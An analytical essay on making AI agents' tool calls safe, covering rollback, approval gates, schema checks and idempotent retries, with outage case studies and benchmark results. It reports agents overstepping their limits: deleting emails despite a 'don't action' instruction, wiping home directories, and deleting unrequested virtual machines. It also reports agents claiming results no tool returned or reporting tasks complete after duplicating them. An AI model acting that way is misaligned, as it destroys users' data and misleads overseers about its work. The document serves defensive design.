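A rollback puts the saved rows back, removes any new ones, and then restores the local files and programs. If the system can't construct an undo for a request, it refuses the request. Taking snapshots and rolling back added 3% to the running time of 50 database tasks and 1% to that of system administration tasks without a remote database. The prototype handles one kind of database connection, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

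Legitimate changes often follow the one that needs undoing, and a rollback can erase them too. For example, a company that restores yesterday's database to recover one deleted table loses today's orders. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a test in which a recovery program had to undo one change to a harness while keeping a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 cases because it also erased the second change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched worked in all 300 cases when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both affected the same part.

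### Compensating transactions

A saga is a long job in which every step has a matching step that compensates for it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the pattern for databases in 1987, and *SagaLLM* (2025) applies it to groups of AI agents. If a travel agent program reserves a flight and then a hotel but fails to reserve a car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight.

Sagas suit outside services that offer a cancel or refund call but no snapshots, but someone has to write a correct compensation for every step, and the compensation can also fail. Other people also see the intermediate state. A hotel may turn away a guest because of a reservation that the program cancels a minute later, and no compensation brings that guest back. Sagas did so badly in Mohammadi and colleagues' test because a sent email has no cancel call.

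Another test compared the methods on shop-assistant tasks in which 30% of the tool calls were made to go wrong, a deliberately extreme rate. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving partial or duplicate effects behind, while sagas completed at most 7%. Restarting from checkpoints reached 53%, but 30 tasks are too few to distinguish that from Atomix's result. Atomix also uses compensation for reversible effects, so the result supports combining compensation with a record of which calls took effect and a gate for calls that nobody can undo, rather than abandoning it.

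### Approval

A control layer could refuse every call that it can't undo. Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in three simulated customer-service settings, and the average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the six models. In the retail setting, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because customers often wanted the changes that the control layer refused. The score measures finished tasks, not prevented harm, but operators are unlikely to keep using a control layer that blocks so much work. The usual alternative is to ask a person for approval.

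In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which a harness shortens a conversation that has become too long for the model's input. Yue explained that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction, in a post included in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent started deleting emails. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

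The details come from Yue's own posts. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed some.

Whatever the exact cause, her approval rule existed only as text that the model had to read and follow. If the harness had held every delete call until Yue pressed a button, no email would have been deleted without her approval, even if the agent failed to follow the instruction. A model can also break an instruction that is still in its context. The small model that Kovalenko and Redchych started from made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in one test, although its instructions told it to confirm before any irreversible action. A "stop" message is also just text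 that the model may fail to follow, whereas a control layer with a stop switch can refuse the next call.

An enforced approval also has to apply to a particular call. POLAR includes an optional rule that looks for a word of consent in the user's recent messages, so a "yes" to one question could authorize something else. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, instead record each approval with the session, the tool and the exact arguments. Permission to email Alice then doesn't cover an email to Bob, or a different message to Alice. Cordon adds a time limit, which keeps an approval given on Monday from authorizing a deletion on Friday.

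An approval step doesn't help if the person approves without reading. Someone who has confirmed forty harmless file edits may well confirm the next request out of habit, even if it deletes a volume. Cordon interrupted all 45 harmful workflows, but an approver who always agrees would have let them continue. Approval also takes time. In the runs where every request was approved, the average workflow took 31 seconds instead of 26.

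One response is to ask for approval less often. With snapshots or a shadow copy, an agent can edit files freely and ask once before applying all the changes, though a single large request can be harder to judge than several small ones. The system can also ask only about irreversible calls. If the release agent makes forty calls and only the announcement and the charge need approval, the manager sees two requests and has a reason to read both. But if a call is wrongly labeled reversible, it runs without her approval.

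A second model could review the calls instead of a person. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with AgentDoG, which could reject any action it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks under this review, while a smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well as before. The researchers didn't measure how much harm the reviewer prevented.

### Recovery after an incident

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) assume that some harm will happen anyway. Each rule in their system names a tool, describes an incident in ordinary language and specifies a remedy. After every call to that tool, the agent inspects its environment and judges whether the incident has occurred. If it finds, for example, that it has copied a confidential file into an unprotected folder, it deletes the copy, checks that no other confidential files are exposed, and ends the task. It then writes a new rule that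 blocks similar plans.

Xiao and colleagues tested how well an agent could detect and repair incidents in 25 categories of risky coding tasks. The agent detected 542 of the 567 incidents. They treat 18 of the categories as beyond remedy, including deleted files and confidential data posted online. These categories accounted for 445 incidents, and the agent could at best prevent them from happening again. It repaired all 122 incidents in the other seven categories. In a simulated household, where an agent can wipe up a spill or take a fork out of a microwave, it repaired 134 of 143 incidents.

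AIR's checks raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agent finished only 8 of its 35. The checks made harmless tasks take about 1.4 times as long. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rules, some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file when no copy existed. Because the agent itself interprets the rules and judges the result, AIR depends on the quality of the model, unlike an outbox or a snapshot.

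For harm that nobody can repair, Hua and colleagues propose paying the user. The company that provides the agent deposits money and promises that the agent will follow certain rules, such as never deleting anything without permission. If a user reports a violation, an independent verifier checks the log of tool calls, and the user is paid from the deposit if the violation is confirmed. In tests on three benchmarks, the checks caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. The figure rose to 79.8% when the harness recorded approvals and security-relevant actions as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. False positives were at about 7% in both cases.

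## Invalid arguments and wrong arguments

An invalid argument breaks the rules a tool declares for the name, type, format or range of its inputs. A wrong argument follows those rules but specifies the wrong thing or amount. A call with a wrong argument can act on the wrong thing even if it has narrow permissions, a person's approval and a working undo.

Suppose the schema for `charge_customer` requires a whole number for the amount and allows three currencies: `EUR`, `USD` and `GBP`. The correct call charges 1,200 euros to customer C-1047.

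| Customer | Amount | Currency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C-1047` | `"€1,200"` | `EUR` | Invalid, because the amount is text |
| `C-1047` | missing | `EUR` | Invalid, because the tool requires an amount |
| `C-1047` | `1200` | `EURO` | Invalid, because `EURO` is not on the list |
| `C-1074` | `1200` | `EUR` | Wrong, because another firm pays |
| `C-1047` | `12000` | `EUR` | Wrong, because of an extra zero |
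| `C-1047` | `1200` | `EUR` | Right if the provider counts in euros, wrong if it counts in cents |

The three invalid calls fail before any money moves, with an error message that describes what to fix. The wrong calls succeed, and the provider returns a charge number as it would for the correct call, so the caller has no reason to check them.

Arguments are invalid if the tool's contract rejects them, and wrong if the contract accepts them but they don't do what the responsible person wants. Software can check whether arguments are invalid, but not whether they are wrong, because that depends on what the person had in mind. A tool's author can tighten the contract so that some wrong arguments become invalid, but a tighter contract can also reject arguments that the person wants. For example, a cap of 2,000 euros per charge stops a charge mistakenly entered as 12,000 euros, but it also blocks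 payment of a legitimate invoice for 5,000.

### Three outages that began with a value

Many websites keep their files in S3, an AWS storage service. On 28 February 2017, its billing system was running slowly, and an engineer ran a command from an established procedure to remove a few servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* reports that the engineer entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended. Some of these servers supported the index of stored objects, and others supported the system that allocates space for new ones. Both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to recover.

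The engineer had permission to run the command, and the tool accepted the input. AWS later changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would leave a system below its minimum capacity, so an input that would remove too many servers is now invalid.

In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, wanted to delete an old add-on app from its customers' sites. According to its *Post-Incident Review on the Atlassian April 2022 outage*, the team that requested the deletion supplied the IDs of whole sites instead of the IDs of the app on those sites. The deletion API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted the matching app or site without a warning. In 23 minutes, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers, some of whom waited two weeks to get them back.

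Atlassian had taken three precautions, all of which tested the script, but the fault was in the IDs it received. Colleagues reviewed which endpoint the script called and how, but did not check the IDs. Engineers tried it in the staging environment, where these IDs did not exist, so the test could not reveal the mistake. They then ran it on 30 production sites, where it worked because somebody had compiled the correct IDs for those sites before the misunderstanding.

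In May 2024, a blank parameter caused Google Cloud to delete a private cloud on which UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, ran much of its business. Google's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff left the parameter blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in 2023. The tool filled in a default, a fixed one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. Google sent no advance notice because its software warned customers only about deletions they had requested themselves.

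Members could not get into their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered with the help of backups, some in Google's separate storage service and some made with another company's software. The damage came a year after the faulty call, so someone watching the system for trouble soon after the call would have noticed nothing.

### Paths that lead somewhere else

A file path is a difficult argument to check because the location it refers to depends on the machine. The shell first replaces variables with their values, and the operating system then follows any links. A check on the text of the path can therefore approve one location while the command changes another.

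In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the story rests on one person's account. The agent's job included rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders and followed them into the working files, as SC Media UK explains in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The deletion also ruined the project's Git database, including the file history.

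It was appropriate to clean up the test environment, so a rule that checked the folder's name against a list of permitted folders would have allowed the call. A delete script that follows junctions would have done the same damage without a model.

Variables caused several deletions of whole home directories, the folders that hold all of a user's files. In July 2026, people coding with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began to report missing files. Matt Shumer, the founder of OthersideAI, lost nearly everything on his Mac, according to *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026). *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* (Jucan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed such deletions and called them rare, honest mistakes.

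DoNews' *OpenAI回应GPT-5.6 Sol误删用户文件事件* attributes the deletion of user files to a faulty override of `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, in sessions with full access and no sandbox. DoNews published this as machine-generated text, so the detail needs some caution, but the mechanism is familiar. A program can set `HOME` to a temporary folder, work there, and finish by deleting `$HOME`. If the new setting applied only to an earlier command, the shell expands `$HOME` to the real home directory, and the same delete command removes that instead.

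A month later Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, lost 700 GB of data and a week's work while an agent was testing a safeguard against this kind of accident. He had asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder under `/tmp` and clean it up afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision" during a test involving both `/tmp` and the home directory, and suggests that an automatic switch to a weaker model may have contributed. In another case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, an agent making a routine backup mistook the home directory for a temporary copy and deleted it.

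### Stricter contracts

The developers of these tools could have made many of the wrong arguments invalid. Each rule below catches one kind of mistake but still allows a similar one.

| Rule | Becomes invalid | Still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: accept only listed values | `production` in a tool that accepts `test` or `staging` | `staging` when the user meant `test` |
| Typed identifier: one kind of ID per parameter | A site's ID in a call that deletes an app | The ID of another customer's app |
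| Range: limit the amount | A removal that leaves too few servers | A smaller number that is also a mistake |
| No silent default: require a choice | A blank term for a private cloud | A one-year term that somebody picks by accident |
| Resolved path: check the real location | A link that leads out of the test folder | The wrong subfolder inside it |

An ordinary schema can specify an enumeration, a fixed range or a required field in one line. It can do the same for a typed identifier if the IDs include their type, by requiring a string that starts with `app_`, for example. Atlassian could also have offered separate tools for deleting apps and deleting sites, each of which rejects the other's IDs.

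A schema can't express AWS's minimum-capacity rule, because a schema contains only fixed values and how many servers it is safe to remove depends on how many are running at that moment. Either the tool has to look up the running count, or a control layer has to do so before it passes the call on.

Redundancy can catch wrong values that have the right type. Bank account numbers often contain check digits calculated from the other digits, so most typing errors produce an invalid number. If the company's customer IDs included a suitable check digit, C-1074 would not be a valid ID. The charge tool could also require the customer's name along with the ID and refuse the call if the two don't match. The name check works for people and scripts, but an agent that has picked the wrong customer from a list will probably copy that customer's name too.

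Other restrictions have to come from the company that runs the caller, because the tool's author can't know them. For example, Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme includes promises not to pay merchants outside an approved list, not to make any payment above a set amount, and not to send data to recipients who are not on a list. A control layer can check such rules using only the call's arguments. For the release job, a rule that the customer must be C-1047 and the amount 1,200 would prevent a wrong charge, but somebody has to write a new rule for every release and could mistype it.

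Resolving a path takes more work because the software has to expand the variables, convert the result to an absolute path, follow any links, and compare the final location with the permitted folder. These steps would not have been enough in the junction case, because the call named a real folder with the junctions inside it. The delete tool also has to recognize each junction and remove it without entering the folder it points to.

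How the caller passes the path also matters. A tool such as `delete_folder` receives a path as a separate argument, which software can resolve and check. A general `run_command` tool receives a line of text, and a control layer would have to predict how the shell will interpret it. The safest place for the check is inside the tool, directly before the deletion, as with the sandboxes that Adam and colleagues propose.

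Stricter contracts break callers that relied on the looser ones. They can also backfire with agents, because each newly required field is another value that the model has to find and may make up.

### How agents get arguments wrong

*ToolScan*, a 2024 benchmark, sorted the tool-use errors of language models into seven types: too few calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, repeated calls, invented function names, and malformed output. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) list these types in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 studies of agent failures. A strict schema check can detect wrong argument names and types, invented function names, and malformed output, but not a wrong value of the right type or a call that the agent never made.

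*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks only at parameters. Three annotators read an agent's runs and grouped the failures they found. They revised the groups until they agreed almost perfectly, and ended up with five groups.

| Failure | What the model does | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out a parameter that the task needs | Only if the schema requires it |
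| Redundant information | Adds one that the user never asked for, such as a limit on results | No |
| Hallucinated name | Uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have | Yes, if the schema forbids extra names |
| Task deviation | Gives a value that doesn't fit the task, such as the wrong region | Rarely |
| Specification mismatch | Breaks the documented type, range or format | Only if the schema contains the rule |

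In their example of a task deviation, a user asks about Australia and the agent sets the region to `US`. If the agent instead writes `Australia` where the tool requires an abbreviation, that is a specification mismatch, which is much less dangerous because the tool rejects the call.

To find causes, Xiong and colleagues took 600 runs per model in which the parameters were correct and altered the model's input in 15 ways. They removed or falsified parts of the tool's documentation, removed values from the user's request or added distracting ones, and damaged the replies from earlier tools. Invented parameter names came mainly from the models themselves, while the other failures depended on the input.

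Removing one value from the request had a particularly large effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo, already an old model at the time, deviated from the task in about 58% of these runs, compared with 19% when the researchers removed the parameter descriptions from the documentation and 46% when they declared false data types. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the relative effect of removing the value, because Xiong and colleagues scored every call against the original one, so even a sensible guess at the missing value counted as a deviation.

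When a request lacks a required value, a careful assistant would ask for it. NoisyToolBench, a study cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, found that models tend to invent a plausible value instead. The study traces this to their training, in which they learn to continue a text and so to fill in a value where one is expected. For `charge_customer`, the continuation after "amount" is a number, and an invented number passes every check on type and range.

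A more recent model replaced values that the user had given it. 鹭羽 relays a case from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user asked the agent to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. When the agent couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly deleted their working folders. It stopped when the user objected, and admitted that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI said the model interprets its instructions too liberally and tends to assume that it may do whatever the user has not clearly forbidden.

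Those machine numbers were all valid, and the machines existed. The safest outcome would have been an error. If the agent's request to delete machine 1 had returned "no such machine" and the agent had then stopped, nobody's work would have been affected.

Ordinary code makes similar mistakes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied a benchmark in which a program wrote each task together with the tool calls that were supposed to be correct. In 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify, the stored calls contradicted the task, often because the program picked a random product or date for the question and then picked another for the answer.

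### Schema checks and constrained decoding

A schema check, or validation, confirms that every required parameter is present and that each value fits the declared type, range or list of allowed values. If something doesn't fit, the software blocks the call and returns an error that names the faulty parameter. The check takes almost no time and works the same way for a script, a CI bot and an agent.

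When a tool call contains an unknown parameter, software can reject the call, or drop the parameter and run the rest. Suppose a caller wants a preview and sends `dryrun: true` to a delete tool whose parameter is `dry_run`. If the software drops the misspelled parameter, the tool deletes the files.

Constrained decoding prevents invalid arguments at an earlier point, while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Normally the software picks from all of them. With constrained decoding, it proceeds as follows:

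1. It converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may follow which.
2. At each position it works out which tokens could still lead to a call that fits the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and picks from the remaining ones.
4. It repeats this until the call is complete.

After `"currency": "` in our example, the only tokens left are those that begin `EUR`, `USD` or `GBP`. The model can't write `EURO`.

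Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of a finished call, and it can turn an invalid argument into a wrong one. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay in Swiss francs, but the schema lists only three other currencies. An unconstrained model would write `CHF`, and the tool would reject it. A constrained model that has begun the call has to finish it with one of the listed currencies, such as euros, and the customer is billed in the wrong currency. The developer can reduce this problem by adding a value such as `unknown`, which makes the harness stop and ask.

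Constrained decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities, so only the model's operator can provide it. A control layer between the caller and the tool has to work with the finished call. Structured calling modes also have their own problems. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, on Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tasks with several functions, models in dedicated function-calling modes got the number of calls wrong about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

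### Repair within a budget

When a check rejects an agent's call, the harness can hand the error to the model and let it try again. Without a limit the model may go on forever, and each failed attempt adds text to its input that can confuse the later steps. Zhe, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*, describe a system, RETO, that allows five repairs per task:

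1. A gate checks that the required parameters are present and that types and listed values match the schema. It drops unknown parameters.
2. If the call passes, the system runs it. If it fails, the system holds it back and writes a short diagnosis of the errors.
3. The system first tries a mechanical correction, such as deleting a parameter that the tool didn't expect. This needs no model.
4. If that doesn't help, a model receives the schema, the arguments and the error, and proposes new arguments.
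5. Every corrected call goes through the gate again before it runs.
6. Once the five repairs are used up, the system records further errors and moves on.

The repairs happen outside the main conversation, so they don't clutter the agent's input. At the end, the model must write its answer from the tool results, and it is instructed to admit any gaps.

In step 4, the model may again invent a value. If the gate reports a missing amount, any positive whole number will pass. For calls with side effects, a safer design would repair the format of a value, for example by turning `"€1,200"` into `1200`, and would ask the user for missing values. RETO also repairs calls that failed while running. Some of those may have had an effect before returning the error, and the corrected call then adds to that effect.

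### How far schema checks raise task success

Zhe and colleagues tested RETO on StableToolBench, a collection of tasks with simulated versions of real web services. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B completed 49.5% of the solvable tasks with RETO, compared with 9.5% and 12.2% with two older methods. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0% to 17.1%.

Only part of the gain comes from the gate and the repairs, because RETO also puts the tools in order and shows the model only those for the current step. Switching off the repairs noticeably lowered the success rate on all three test sets, and switching off the ordering lowered it too. A language model, GPT-4o, decided which tasks counted as solved, which is a weakness given what Gurram found about such judges.

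Gurram's own comparison involves no gate. The agents in that study saw the names and descriptions of their tools but not the parameter schemas, so they often guessed, writing `duration` for `duration_minutes` or even copying the placeholder `param` from the instructions. When GPT-4o-mini was shown the schemas in a second run, its share of correct tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Seeing the schemas removed most of the malformed calls, but the model still got nearly half of the tasks wrong.

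A monitor that stopped an agent at its second schema or tool error achieved less. It also stopped answers containing numbers that no tool had returned. For GPT-4o-mini, it cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%, but it refused to answer a third of the tasks. Refusing the same number at random would have cut the share to 37.1%. Gurram had scored these answers with a crude text comparison, and under a stricter method the monitor's choices were no better than random. Once the agent could see the schemas, the error rule hardly ever triggered.

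Schema checks help most when callers are likely to get the call format wrong, because the model is weak, the documentation is poor or the API has just changed. They block malformed calls, so they do little for callers that rarely make them.

### One wrong argument in the first call

Gurram also measured what happens when a wrong argument gets through. Each agent did the same task twice, once without interference. In the other run, Gurram's software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one important value with a wrong but valid one: Manchester for London, another patient's number, a date 180 days off, a related drug, or the ID of an event that didn't exist. The tool ran with the false value, and the agent received the result and carried on.

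The tools were simulations of systems such as a calendar, a weather service and a medical office, so Gurram could calculate the correct result for each task. A program did all the scoring, without human or model judges. It checked whether the agent had called the right tools, whether they had run with the right parameters, whether the right changes had taken place, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct results.

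| | Pairs of runs | Wrong without the false value | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Pairs where the altered run made calls and none broke a schema | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The difference over all pairs is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4 to 25.5. The second row shows the effect more clearly, since a false value cannot affect a run whose calls never execute. But Gurram selected those pairs by what happened in the altered run, so the 44.7-point difference in that row is descriptive, not a clean causal estimate.

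Agents got 516 tasks right when left alone, but failed 286 of them with the false value. In 157 of these failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, and in most of the 157 it reported figures that the correct result didn't support. Other runs ended with the task incomplete or refused, and in 27 the agent claimed a result that no tool had returned.

Gurram calls recovery rare, which may be slightly too strong. In the second row's runs, 91 of the 277 tasks that agents could otherwise do still ended correctly, and under the scoring rules this normally takes a call with the right value. The other two thirds did not end correctly. Even though the agent itself had written London, it usually used the Manchester weather figures it got back.

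Error rates rose by 25 to 36 points for five of the seven models. They barely changed for the other two, for reasons unrelated to robustness. Gemini-2.0-Flash made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and usually wrote an answer before the harness could run anything. GPT-4o-mini made many calls that failed the schema check.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may notice a mismatch more often. Each task ran only once in each condition, and Gurram altered only the first call. The missing schemas and the simulated tools also affect the numbers. The finding about form depends less on the models. The monitor's error rule fired in 3.2% of the 374 runs with a false value and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without a false value, because calls with false values ran normally and gave the rule nothing to detect.

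Asking another model to judge the final answer doesn't reliably help either. When three language models voted on the same 1,085 pairs, the measured effect of the false value was 2.5 points, small enough to be chance. The models saw the answer and a description of the task but not the result that the right call would have returned, so a wrong temperature, for example, could look fine to them.

Gurram suggests comparing the arguments that actually run with the user's request, for instance with the city or patient the user named. A control layer could do this without knowing anything about the model, if it has both the request and the call. In a replay of the recorded runs, such a check separated the altered calls from the others. Gurram gives this little weight because the software had inserted values that were not in the request, which partly guaranteed the result.

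For the release job, the control layer would check the manager's task for `C-1047` and `1200` and hold the charge if either was missing. It would also have stopped the deletion of machines 5, 6 and 7. But many correct values never appear in a request. A user may write "tomorrow" when the tool needs a date, or give a firm's name when the agent has to look up the number. Gurram had to exclude tasks with relative dates from scoring for much the same reason.

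The control layer could also accept values from earlier tool replies, which would let the looked-up number through. But if the lookup returns two firms with similar names, the check accepts either firm's number. The agent that deleted the wrong machines had presumably also read their numbers in a list, so this check would have let that call pass. A control layer that accepts only values the user gave, however, would interrupt a good deal of ordinary work to ask the user.

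## Retrying when the outcome is unknown

A charge with the right customer and the right amount still does harm if the caller makes it twice, and this tends to happen after a timeout. Suppose the release job asks the payment provider to collect 1,200 euros from C-1047, waits 30 seconds and gives up on the reply. All it has learned is that no reply arrived in time. This is an unknown outcome, a state in which the caller can't tell whether the effect happened. Three different histories would look the same to the release job:

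- The network lost the request, so the provider will never execute it.
- The provider took the money, but the network lost the reply.
- The request is still in flight. It may be sitting in a queue, and the provider will take the money a few minutes from now.

An error message can be just as ambiguous, because a server may return HTTP status 500 (internal error) after it has made the change.

The caller can respond in several ways, and the customer pays a different number of times depending on the history.

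| Response to the timeout | Never executed | Reply lost | Still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the charge again | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Stop | Never | Once | Once |
| List the customer's charges, and resend if this one is missing | Once | Once | Twice |
| Wait, then list the charges and resend if this one is missing | Once | Once | Once if the wait was long enough, otherwise twice |
| Resend with the same idempotency key | Once | Once | Once |

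An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once. The rows that involve a list assume the list is up to date. If the list lags, it can omit a recent charge, and the customer may pay twice even though the first charge succeeded and only the reply was lost.

Not retrying guarantees that an effect happens at most once, and resending until a reply arrives guarantees that it happens at least once. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both guarantees as relatively simple, and exactly once as more difficult. Some systems therefore let the programmer choose between the two simpler ones. AWS's durable workflows, which resume after an interruption, rerun an interrupted step by default. For steps such as charging a card, AWS instead recommends at-most-once execution with retries switched off,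 which means somebody has to find out whether an interrupted charge went through.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking for a charge before resending it, however many times, cannot rule out duplicates if requests may arrive late and the maximum delay is unknown.

The proof compares two cases. In both, a charge request times out at time *t*₀, and the service has no idempotency keys, so each request it executes makes a separate charge. In the first case, the original request never executes. In the second, it executes after a delay δ. The list of charges may lag behind the actual charges by a time λ.

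Take any policy that chooses its actions only from what the caller can observe, such as replies, lists of charges and the clock. Suppose that in the first world this policy always gets the customer charged within a time *T* after the timeout. Then it charges the customer twice in the second world whenever

δ > *T* + λ.

1. In the first world, the original request never takes effect, so the policy can only succeed by sending another one. It does this no later than *t*₀ + *T*.
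2. In the second world, the original request is still in flight at that moment. Every list of charges has come back without it, exactly as in the first world.
3. The policy has made the same observations in both worlds, so it also sends another request in the second.
4. The original request then executes as well, and the customer has paid twice.

For example, if the release job always resolves a missing charge within ten minutes and the list lags by up to two minutes, any request that arrives more than twelve minutes late leads to a double charge. Neither more frequent checks nor a more capable model would help, because nothing observable distinguishes a delayed request from a lost one until it is too late to prevent the double charge.

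The proof assumes that the policy always finishes the job in the first world. It doesn't apply to a caller that sometimes leaves the job unfinished, for instance by reporting the charge as uncertain or asking a person who can inspect the provider's systems. It also doesn't apply if the service guarantees that every request executes within a known time Δ or not at all. The caller can then wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and check once, since any charge that will ever appear is visible by then. Li notes that few services document such a bound.

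### How idempotency keys work

An idempotency key lets the service check a retry against its record of what it has already executed. The caller generates a unique string for a charge and sends it with every attempt. When the service receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of taking the money again. This makes the charge idempotent, or safe to repeat.

Li's second proposition is that keys are enough. It assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The caller's policy is to resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The proof is short:

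1. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including one that is still in flight and any that the network delivers twice. The service executes at most one of them.
2. The caller continues until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one has executed.
3. The effect has therefore happened exactly once.

The first step fails if the original request had no key, because the service can't match that request to a retry that has one.

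*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) specifies how servers should handle keys on the web. The proposed internet standard was still a draft in October 2026, but payment companies such as Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay already use a header of that name. A server that receives a repeated key while the original request is still running should return a conflict error, status 409. If the key arrives with different contents, the server should return status 422, which protects a caller that accidentally reuses a key for another charge. The draft also requires services to publish any rule about when keys expire.

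An idempotency key can expire before someone reruns a job by hand. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its API may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which a request with that key is treated as new. If the release job times out on Friday evening and a colleague reruns it on Monday with the same key, the customer may pay twice.

Version 1 also departs from the proposition because Stripe saves the reply to the first request once execution has begun and returns it to every retry, even if it was a 500 error. A caller that resends until it gets a success could get the same error each time. It would have to find out what happened to the charge before trying again with a new key. In version 2, Stripe instead tries to complete failed or partly finished work when it receives a retry.

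### The LIMBO experiment

Li built LIMBO, a simulated company with billing, email, social media, tickets, a database and software deployment, to find out how agents deal with unknown outcomes. The tasks resembled the release job. In one, the agent had to announce a product release on two platforms, open a ticket and email a summary. Each instruction ended with a request that the agent perform every action exactly once.

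During a run, LIMBO attached a fault to one of the agent's writes, which are calls that change something. The twelve kinds of fault included timeouts, misleading errors and half-finished batches. LIMBO recorded every committed effect in a ledger separate from the agent's own reports, and a program graded the run against this ledger. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

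The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models from five providers. Most runs used a minimal harness, and others used one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the minimal harness, the six frontier models produced duplicates at very different rates depending on the fault.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What really happened | Runs with a duplicate |
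|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The write executed | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | HTTP status 500 | The write executed | 8% |
| Late commit | Timeout | The write executes 90 seconds after the request | 56% |
| Redelivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked before acting, which prevented duplicate writes when only the reply was missing. Two weaker models duplicated 18% of the writes with a lost acknowledgement and 47% of those with a misleading error.

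The same habit of checking before retrying led to duplicates when commits were late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted an announcement on the simulated LinkedIn, got a timeout, checked the recent posts, found nothing and posted again. The first post then appeared as well, and the agent reported the task as completed. In the same situation, GPT-6 Astra contacted the simulated on-call operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once.

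Agents that waited before resending did no better: all 123 that waited at least a minute produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using lists with a documented lag, and they counted the lag from the error, but it starts only when the write executes. If an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and the Sent folder is two minutes behind, the email can still be missing three minutes after the request.

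Redelivery rates barely differed between models. The agent receives a normal success message, so it has no reason to investigate, and only a key sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate. The 74% therefore reflects the mix of tools in LIMBO more than the models. In an analysis of what explains the duplicates, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation when an immediate check could reveal the outcome. When it couldn't, the tool's contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

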